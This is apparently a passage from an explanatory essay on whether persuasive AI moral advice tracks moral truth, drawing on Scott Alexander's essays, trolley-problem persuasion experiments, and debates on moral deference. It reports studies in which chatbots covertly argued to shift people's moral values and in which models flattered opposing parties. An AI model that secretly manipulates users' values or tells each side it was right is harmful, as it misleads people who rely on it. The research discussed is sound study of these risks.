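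These examples show how an inverted truth advantage could arise without anyone lying, but they rely on Alexander's own opinions about who was right, so they don't establish how common the problem is. They also suggest that an average can mislead, since a model might have a likelihood ratio of 1.14 across a set of reasoning puzzles but well below 1 on a subject where the false answer has the simpler explanation.

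### When to ignore a good argument

If you can't check an argument and don't trust the adviser, you might do best to ignore it. Alexander defends this in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, first published in 2013. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's unorthodox account of ancient history and found it obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, and the replies to the rebuttals convinced him too.

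Reading other cranks helped. Their theories were also convincing, but they contradicted one another. If five rival theories all convince you and at most one can be true, at least four of the arguments misled you. Alexander concluded that he couldn't judge arguments in this field and decided to accept what professors of archaeology believe. His reasoning follows from Bayes' rule. If false arguments convince you as often as true ones, *T* equals *F*, and the formula leaves you at *p*, where you started.

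He applies this policy only to fields he knows little about and that are full of deceptive arguments, though he thinks most people should apply it more widely. Someone who acts on every argument they can't refute can be manipulated by any clever extremist or swindler. But he admits that only people who take strange arguments seriously can discover that something basic is wrong.

Alexander goes further than the mathematics justifies when he says he would refuse to admit even the slightest possibility that a revisionist historian was right. An argument with a likelihood ratio of 1 should leave your original estimate unchanged, whether it was 2% or 30%, not lower it to zero. You also need some basis for that estimate. Alexander notes that people dismiss whatever sounds weird to them, and in some circles it sounds weird to say that astrology doesn't work.

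Relying on experts solves this problem only when you can tell what the experts think. In *Contra Kavanagh On Fideism*, Alexander argues against dismissing disputed claims without looking at the evidence. He describes trying to find out whether a severe premenstrual disorder occurs only in certain cultures. Two magazine articles gave opposite answers. Each cited about five studies and accused the other side of sexism, so he had to compare the studies himself.

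He also recalls believing in Atlantis as a teenager, partly because he had gone diving and seen what looked like underwater pyramids. Sceptics called believers stupid or racist, but none explained the pyramids. He gave up the theory only after learning how natural processes can make rock look artificial and noticing that the books on Atlantis disagreed about where it was. He says the sceptics' refusal to engage prolonged his mistake by years.

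The two essays conflict less than they seem to. Alexander stopped believing in both Velikovsky and Atlantis partly by comparing rival theories, which showed him how often he had wrongly accepted arguments of that kind. He recommends practising on questions where experts already agree, such as whether the drug ivermectin treats COVID-19 (it doesn't). You study the evidence, reach your own conclusion and see whether it matches theirs. If you keep a record, you can estimate your own *T* and *F* for that subject instead of using figures from an experiment on other people. But you can only do this for questions that someone else has already answered reliably.

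## What would this mean for trusting persuasive moral advice?

You can test your judgement of arguments on questions with settled answers, but most moral questions have no settled answers. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to report a friend who fakes expense claims, and it argues convincingly that they should. Researchers can't look up the right answer, so they can't measure whether arguments for true moral conclusions persuade better than arguments for false ones.

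Ethicists can't supply an agreed set of correct answers either. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early AI system that learned medical ethics from a professional ethicist. The ethicist judged cases such as a patient refusing treatment, and scored each possible response on four duties, including respect for autonomy and avoiding harm. The system needed one definitive answer per case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. Medical ethicists disagree about cases, general principles and even whole ethical frameworks, so such a system can at best approximate what its own trainer would say.

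Even without an answer key for moral questions, researchers can check the factual claims in a moral argument and test whether allowing an AI to invent evidence makes the argument more persuasive. Sabour and colleagues came close to such a test in their study of personal conflicts, where adding manipulative tactics made no difference. Researchers can also measure how far moral advice moves people, whichever position it supports.

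### How easily moral advice changes judgements

Two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it several times, in slightly different words, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Sometimes it argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against. They then showed each of 1,851 Americans one of these answers and asked them to judge a trolley problem (*ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, 2023). In one version of this thought experiment, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the "bridge" version, someone must push a stranger off a bridge to stop it.

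In the bridge version, 63% of people thought pushing was right after reading ChatGPT's case for the sacrifice, compared with 25% after reading its case against. The advice also changed judgements in the other version. Yet 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgement without it. The researchers inferred what participants thought they would have judged without the advice, and these judgements still depended on which advice they had read.

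The effect is probably smaller among ordinary readers. The researchers analysed only the 767 people who correctly recalled both who had advised them and what the advice was. Someone who skims the advice is more likely to fail that check and less likely to be swayed.

ChatGPT's arguments apparently had little to do with its influence. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) repeated the bridge experiment with 1,269 people and cut the argument from half the transcripts, leaving only the recommendation. They also told half the participants that the advice came from a "moral advisor" instead of ChatGPT.

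| Source and form of advice | Thought pushing was right when advised to push | Thought pushing was right when advised not to | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% | 43 |
| ChatGPT, recommendation only | 77% | 23% | 54 |
| Moral advisor, with argument | 75% | 18% | 57 |
| Moral advisor, recommendation only | 78% | 19% | 59 |

Including the argument made the gap 11 points smaller when ChatGPT was the source. The margin of error is about 13 points either way, so the argument is unlikely to have widened the gap by more than two or three points. Krügel and colleagues suggest that a dilemma is unpleasant and any advice offers a way out of it. They may be right, but the arguments were a few sentences long and came from a 2022 chatbot. Arguments from a current model that can answer objections might have more effect.

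Research on everyday dilemmas found a similar result. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used choices between self-interest and altruism, such as whether to offer a partner the last slice of pizza. In one study, a model gave good reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons for its recommendation. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, while absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. In another study, the model first gave some participants sensible advice and others irrelevant, inappropriate advice, but this made no difference to how persuasive it was on later dilemmas.

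Jones and colleagues found the same with reasoning puzzles. People held a model's bad record against it only when they learned the right answers. People who ask for moral advice seldom get that kind of feedback. For example, if the friend loses their job after the report, that doesn't show that reporting was wrong.

People also change their moral judgements after committing to them. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), participants judged the switch and bridge versions of the trolley problem, then read a model's argument against each judgement. About 32% reversed their judgement in the switch version and 37% in the bridge version. Some might have changed their answer if asked again without the argument, but a complete reversal is a bigger change than a shift of a few points on a scale.

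### Having one model argue for and against

Researchers could repeat the conspiracy experiments with a moral claim, such as that adult children have a duty to care for their ageing parents.

Suppose participants start at an average of 50 out of 100, and the model moves them up 10 points when it argues for the duty and down 10 when it argues against. Being persuaded by this model on that question is then no evidence either way, because the likelihood ratio is about 1. We can conclude this without knowing whether the duty exists.

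Suppose the case for the duty moves people up by 14 points and the case against moves them down by only 6. This wouldn't show that the duty is real and that people can sense it, because two equally strong arguments could produce the same result if the audience started out sceptical. In the table, each argument moves people one-fifth of the way to its end of the scale, so people who start near the bottom have further to move up than down.

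| Audience's average starting rating | Shift when model argues for | Shift when model argues against | Apparent advantage of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | +14 | −6 | +8 |
| 50 | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| 70 | +6 | −14 | −8 |

In general, if each argument covers a share *k* of the available distance and the audience starts at *s*, then

apparent advantage = *k* × (100 − *s*) − *k* × *s* = *k* × (100 − 2*s*)

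A sceptical audience makes the claim look true and a sympathetic one makes it look false, though nothing about parents or duties has changed.

Krügel and colleagues' trolley experiments had no group that judged the dilemma without advice, so estimates of the advice's effect depend on how many people would have approved of pushing the stranger anyway. If 30% would have, ChatGPT's advice with an argument raised approval by 40 points when it favored pushing and lowered it by only 3 when it opposed pushing. If 48% would have, the two effects were nearly equal. Most people disapprove of pushing in other research, so the advice to push probably had the larger effect, but that is little evidence that pushing is right.

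Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured starting views in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, but their study still can't show which side was more persuasive. In Hong Kong, 53 people rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a scale from 1 to 9. They then talked with a chatbot for five minutes about each act or, as a control, about a neutral topic such as cats and dogs. The chatbot secretly argued for leniency if the person's rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5.

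Among the 26 people who received both kinds of argument, those for strictness raised the average rating from 3.2 to 4.4, while those for leniency lowered it from 7.5 to 7.1. The arguments for strictness moved ratings much more, even as a share of the room left on the scale (about 22% against 6%). But the chatbot never argued both sides of the same act to people with the same starting view. Perhaps it is easier to point out a harm someone has overlooked than to excuse one they have already noticed.

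Chance could also have favoured strictness. When people rate the same thing again, an unusually low or high rating tends to move back toward the average. Participants' first ratings averaged about 6, so the low ratings were roughly twice as far from the average as the high ones and had more room to drift back. The control group's average didn't change, but that group included both low and high ratings, whose drifts would partly cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled out this explanation for the chatbot's effect. Even so, comparing the two directions fairly would require a separate control group for each.

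Starting everyone at 50 would remove the simplest problem but leave others. Someone who answers 50 can still hold values that make one argument much more appealing than the other. The model may also argue better for its default position, a problem that already affects experiments with factual questions. Models do seem to have moral leanings. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that they prefer doing nothing to acting, even more strongly than people do. A model with that leaning might defend inaction more skilfully whether or not inaction is right.

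Researchers could repeat the test with different audiences and with models that have different leanings. If one side kept winning, they would have found something stable about people. Whether that was also evidence of moral truth would depend on how well people's moral sense tracks the truth, which is itself in dispute. An audience in a society that practises slavery might reliably find the case for slavery more convincing than the case against it. Equal shifts are therefore more informative than unequal ones, because they show that a particular model's persuasiveness doesn't indicate which side is right, while unequal shifts have too many possible causes.

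### Two moral theories, equally persuasive

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to this test in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*. They randomly assigned 124 people to discuss 20 dilemmas with one of two versions of GPT-4o they had built. One version reasoned as a deontologist, who holds that some acts are wrong because they break moral rules, even if they do good. The other reasoned as a utilitarian, who judges acts by their effect on overall well-being.

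In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act does more good than harm, so the theories disagree about it. In the other ten it doesn't, so both theories reject it. Psychologists use this contrast to separate two tendencies. Let *U* be the chance that a person decides by consequences, and *D* the chance that they reject the harm on principle when they don't. Then

share of harms rejected when the theories agree = *U* + (1 − *U*) × *D*

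share of harms rejected when they disagree = (1 − *U*) × *D*

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *U*, and substituting *U* into either equation gives *D*. For example, someone who rejects 90% of the harms when the theories agree and 60% when they disagree has a *U* of 0.3 and a *D* of about 0.86.

Each model strengthened its own tendency and left the other about the same. After the conversations, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in *D* and 0.98 in *U*, with each group scoring higher on its own model's tendency. The two tendencies are measured on separate scales, so these numbers don't show that the models were equally persuasive, but there is no sign that either theory was much more persuasive than the other.

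This is a serious problem for anyone who takes persuasion as a sign of moral insight, because random assignment decided which theory each participant moved toward. A defender could reply that both theories contain some truth and that each group learned something, which would fit the finding that neither tendency displaced the other. But the participants also had to give verdicts. Where the theories conflict, a higher *U* means accepting more harms and a higher *D* means rejecting more, and opposite verdicts on the same act can't both be right.

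The influence may extend to questions the models never raised. In a second experiment with 274 Americans, Lyu and colleagues asked about 11 new policies, from abortion rights to the death penalty. They estimated that the deontological model made people less willing to vote for each one by strengthening their *D*. The researchers think that people who worry more about breaking moral rules become warier of any change. The utilitarian model had no consistent effect of this kind. These estimates assume that stronger *D* causes people to oppose the policies. The experiment couldn't test this directly because the researchers didn't assign *D* at random.

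### Does persuasiveness show moral insight?

Suppose models persuade people of false factual claims at least as easily as true ones. Then being persuaded of a factual claim is little evidence that it is true. If moral persuasion works the same way, a moral adviser's persuasiveness shows only that it is good at persuading. The conclusion would be stronger if false claims were more persuasive than true ones, but it holds even if they are equally persuasive. Each step of this argument can be challenged.

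Results from factual questions may not transfer to moral advice. Right answers had their clearest advantage over wrong ones when people were confident, could check the evidence or heard an opponent. Someone torn over a dilemma is unsure, usually hears one adviser and has no answer to check. Moral advice therefore resembles the conditions in which right answers had little or no advantage. On the other hand, people may be better at recognising cruelty than at solving a physics puzzle about the water level in a swimming pool. In Landes and colleagues' study, participants responded poorly to absurd reasons, which suggests that they filter moral arguments to some extent. But absurd reasons are the easiest to spot, and a model can try to persuade people without using them.

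It also matters how much of a moral argument people can check. The case for reporting the friend might include the claims that the company protects employees who report fraud, that the friend has done this for years, and that loyalty doesn't require covering up theft. The user can check the first claim in the staff handbook and perhaps find evidence on the second, but can't settle the third by looking it up.

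The more factual premises an argument needs, the more likely it is that at least one is false. In the political conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, 81% of claims were accurate. If a moral argument needed four such claims and their accuracy was independent, all four would be true only 43% of the time (0.81⁴). When a needed premise is false, the argument no longer gives a reason to believe its conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true.

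Checking facts doesn't help with a trolley problem, because the problem states all the facts. It would help more with the questions people bring to chatbots, where much of the disagreement is about what happened and what will happen next. The experiments on factual questions are therefore more relevant to moral advice that depends on facts than to advice that depends on principles.

People can still test a principle, at least partly, by seeing what else it implies. If a model argues that it is always right to sacrifice one person to save five, the user can ask whether a surgeon should kill a healthy patient to give organs to five others. Most people would say no, so the principle has to be dropped or limited unless the model can explain why the cases differ. This test catches arguments that rely on overly broad principles, but it treats people's reactions to clear cases as evidence, and a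 model might change those reactions too.

In the experiments, two weeks was not long enough for clever rhetoric to wear off and leave only the effect of good reasons. In Lyu and colleagues' study, the gap between the groups shrank from 0.90 to 0.53 standard deviations for *D* and from 0.98 to 0.73 for *U*. Teng and colleagues' participants kept both their stricter and their more lenient judgements for two weeks, though only 47 of the 53 returned. Rhetoric might still wear off over a longer period while good reasons last, in which case waiting before acting on moral advice would help people separate the two.

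*D* fell significantly after the conversations and *U* didn't, but this doesn't show that reflection favours utilitarianism. The researchers didn't report a test of whether the two declines differed, and an idea's influence can fade for reasons unrelated to its truth. Participants also judged the same 20 dilemmas again, so some may have remembered their earlier answers.

Reflection is harder when people don't realise that they have changed. Most of Krügel and colleagues' participants thought the advice had made no difference, so they had no reason to reconsider it. In Teng and colleagues' study, people rated the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the one that chatted about neutral topics. Reflection might work better over years and with opposing voices, as Mill thought, but none of these experiments tests that, and someone who has to decide about the friend by Friday can't wait that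 long.

### Do people recognise good moral advice?

We can also judge a moral adviser by asking people how good its advice is, and models do well on this measure. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 American adults compare moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by people, without telling them which were which. Participants rated GPT-4's more highly. However, the human answers came from university students, and *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues in reply that writing style explains the preference.

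Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o with a stronger human adviser, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the advice column The Ethicist for *The New York Times*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and judged GPT-4o's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

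These ratings measure perceived expertise. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that people who read quickly may have trouble accepting an answer that took Appiah long and serious thought. In the same article, Christian Terwiesch, who ran a similar comparison, says that a persuasive adviser can also persuade people that its advice is good. If he is right, high ratings partly measure persuasion and can't be an independent check on it.

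Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, partly answer Marcus by including people with more training. They compared Appiah's advice with GPT-4's on 20 dilemmas that the column published after the model's release. They gave GPT-4 one example of his writing so that it could imitate his style. Raters chose GPT-4's advice as more useful 57% of the time. The figure was 60% for people recruited online, 51% for business students and 56% for a panel of academics and clergy. Only 11 members of the panel made this comparison, which is too few to tell which adviser experts prefer, but nothing suggests that they saw serious flaws that the other raters missed.

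In the main experiment, with 642 people, 73% preferred to get advice from a human expert before they had seen any advice. After reading the human and AI answers, 53% preferred the human's when the sources were labelled and 46% did when they weren't. So reading the advice reduced people's preference for the human expert, though the labels still mattered somewhat. *A moral Turing test* also found that people agreed more with moral justifications they believed a human had written, regardless of who wrote them.

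Labels can affect how plausible people find the same advice. In Krügel and colleagues' 2025 experiment, people who followed the argued advice rated its plausibility 4.3 out of 6 if they thought it came from ChatGPT and 3.8 if they thought it came from a moral advisor. They rated ChatGPT lower on moral authority, but this didn't make its advice less influential. People's willingness to follow an adviser seems only weakly related to their opinion of it.

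### Should anyone defer to a moral expert?

Philosophers have long debated a similar question about human advisers. Moral deference means accepting a moral claim because someone else says so, without seeing for yourself why it is true. Most of us routinely defer to scientists, believing what physicists say about states of matter, for example, without checking. But it seems odd to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a friend, a priest or an ethics professor said so.

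Alison Hills argues that adults normally have strong reasons not to defer in this way, though she allows there are probably exceptions. She thinks moral life requires understanding why an act is right as well as knowing that it is. A person who reports the friend on a chatbot's word may do the right thing, but couldn't explain why to the friend or recognise when a similar case calls for something different.

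Sarah McGrath sees our discomfort with deferring to others on moral questions as a puzzle for people who believe in moral facts. If such facts exist and some people know them better than others, deferring to those people should be as normal as deferring to physicists. Our discomfort might suggest that we don't think of morality as a body of facts. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests instead that we are uncomfortable because we usually regard other people as our moral equals. It would be strange to drop your own view for that of someone no more likely to be right. On this account, deferring to a chatbot would be reasonable if it had better moral judgement than you, but there is no agreed way to show that it does.

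David Enoch (2014) gives one of the best-known arguments for deferring to moral experts in *A defense of moral deference*. He argues that people have a duty to minimise their risk of acting wrongly, other things being equal. If an expert is more likely to be right than you are, ignoring the expert increases that risk, so deferring can be morally required. Suppose you would be right about cases like the friend's 70% of the time and an adviser would be right 90% of the time. Following the adviser would cut your risk of acting wrongly from 30% to 10%.

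Enoch agrees that deference seems fishy, and attributes this to the emotions behind good moral judgement. A kind person helps a friend because they care directly about the friend's pain, not merely because helping is "the right thing to do". Someone who acts on an expert's word may lack that concern. This would make deference less admirable in one respect without making it a mistake.

His argument depends on the adviser being more reliable than you, and you can't infer this from a persuasive argument if false conclusions persuade equally well. If a company chooses which side its chatbot argues for reasons unrelated to the merits, the chatbot may be right only half the time. Following it would then raise your risk of being wrong from 30% to 50%.

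The usual alternative is to treat the adviser as a source of reasons and judge them yourself. Landes and colleagues recommend this, and argue that the model's indifference to truth then doesn't matter, because you rely on your own judgement. Their argument would be doubtful if less accurate arguments persuaded better than accurate ones. You see only the reasons the model gives you, and if you find bad ones as convincing as good ones, judging them yourself offers little protection. Even if you understand an argument perfectly, you might not know a fact that would defeat it.

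So Hills and Enoch would both have cause for concern. Enoch thinks a listener needs evidence that the adviser is reliable, while Hills thinks the listener needs to be able to tell good moral reasons from bad ones, here when a skilled persuader has selected them. In Krügel's and Landes's experiments, people who received good reasons followed the advice about as often as people who received none, which suggests that many deferred without relying on either.

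### What could earn trust instead?

It is easiest to start by checking whether the advice rests on accurate premises. A user can ask the chatbot to separate its factual claims from its moral ones, then check the facts that matter most. If the chatbot has invented a company policy, for example, the user has good reason to doubt the rest of its advice. Accuracy is only a minimum requirement, because a chatbot can still mislead by using true statements, which is called paltering.

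An adviser that volunteers the best arguments against its own recommendation makes such omissions less likely. Krügel and colleagues suggested in 2023 that users ask for alternative arguments. You can run a version of the both-sides test yourself by opening a new chat and asking for the opposite case. If both cases are equally convincing, neither is much reason to change your original view. But the last argument you read may persuade you more just because it came last. A model can also make the other side look weak by presenting it badly, so it would be better to get the opposing case from someone who believes it.

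People seem willing to hear disagreement, at least from an adviser who shares their values. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values, then showed them three AI advisers' answers to eight everyday dilemmas. One adviser recommended the choice that a participant's values seemed to favour, for reasons based on those values. Another recommended the same choice for different reasons. A third appealed to those values but recommended the opposite choice. For example, it might tell a devoted parent to take a promotion because the money would help the children. Participants chose the third adviser 40% of the time, more often than either of the others.

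Perhaps they wanted to test their views. But the researchers inferred each person's preferred choice from the questionnaire, so some participants may have agreed with the "opposite" advice all along. Shared values are also easy to fake, because a model can use information about what you care about to argue for any conclusion. Participants were more careful about giving the advisers power. When they considered new tasks, they chose to consult none of the advisers 12% of the time, and 38% of the time when the task was to act on their behalf.

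Consistency is more useful than it first appears, because it can expose an unreliable adviser without an answer key. Suppose you ask a model the same yes-or-no moral question many times and it says yes in a share *r* of its answers. If the right answer is yes, it is right *r* of the time, and if the right answer is no, it is right 1 − *r* of the time. Whichever is correct,

highest possible accuracy on that question = the larger of *r* and 1 − *r*

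A model that answers yes to the same yes-or-no moral question 70% of the time can be right at most 70% of the time, and one that answers yes half the time is no more accurate than a coin toss. Early ChatGPT would have done badly on this test of consistency.

Rewording a question without changing its moral content tests the same thing. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers could depend on whether the options were called "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)". *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Small edits to the text made little difference, but telling the story from another point of view often changed the verdict. So if two flatmates each describe the same argument to a model, it may tell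 both that they were right.

Consistent answers show only that an adviser isn't contradicting itself, not that it is right. A model that always sides with the employer is consistent, even when the employer is wrong. Users therefore also need to compare an adviser's answers across cases where they would expect the verdict to change, such as a friend who steals from a charity and one who rounds up a taxi fare.

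A track record can help users judge the parts of moral advice that can eventually be checked. Before deciding whether to report the friend, a user could ask the chatbot what the company's policy says, how such investigations usually end and how the friend is likely to react. The user can check some of these answers at once and others within months. An adviser that keeps getting such answers right deserves more trust about consequences, which moral decisions often depend on.

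That trust shouldn't automatically extend to its principles. A con artist may be excellent at predicting how people will react to a betrayal, but that is different from knowing whether the betrayal is justified. A good record can also lead people to accept a later error, as it did in Jones and colleagues' first experiment, and with moral advice they might never find out that they were misled.
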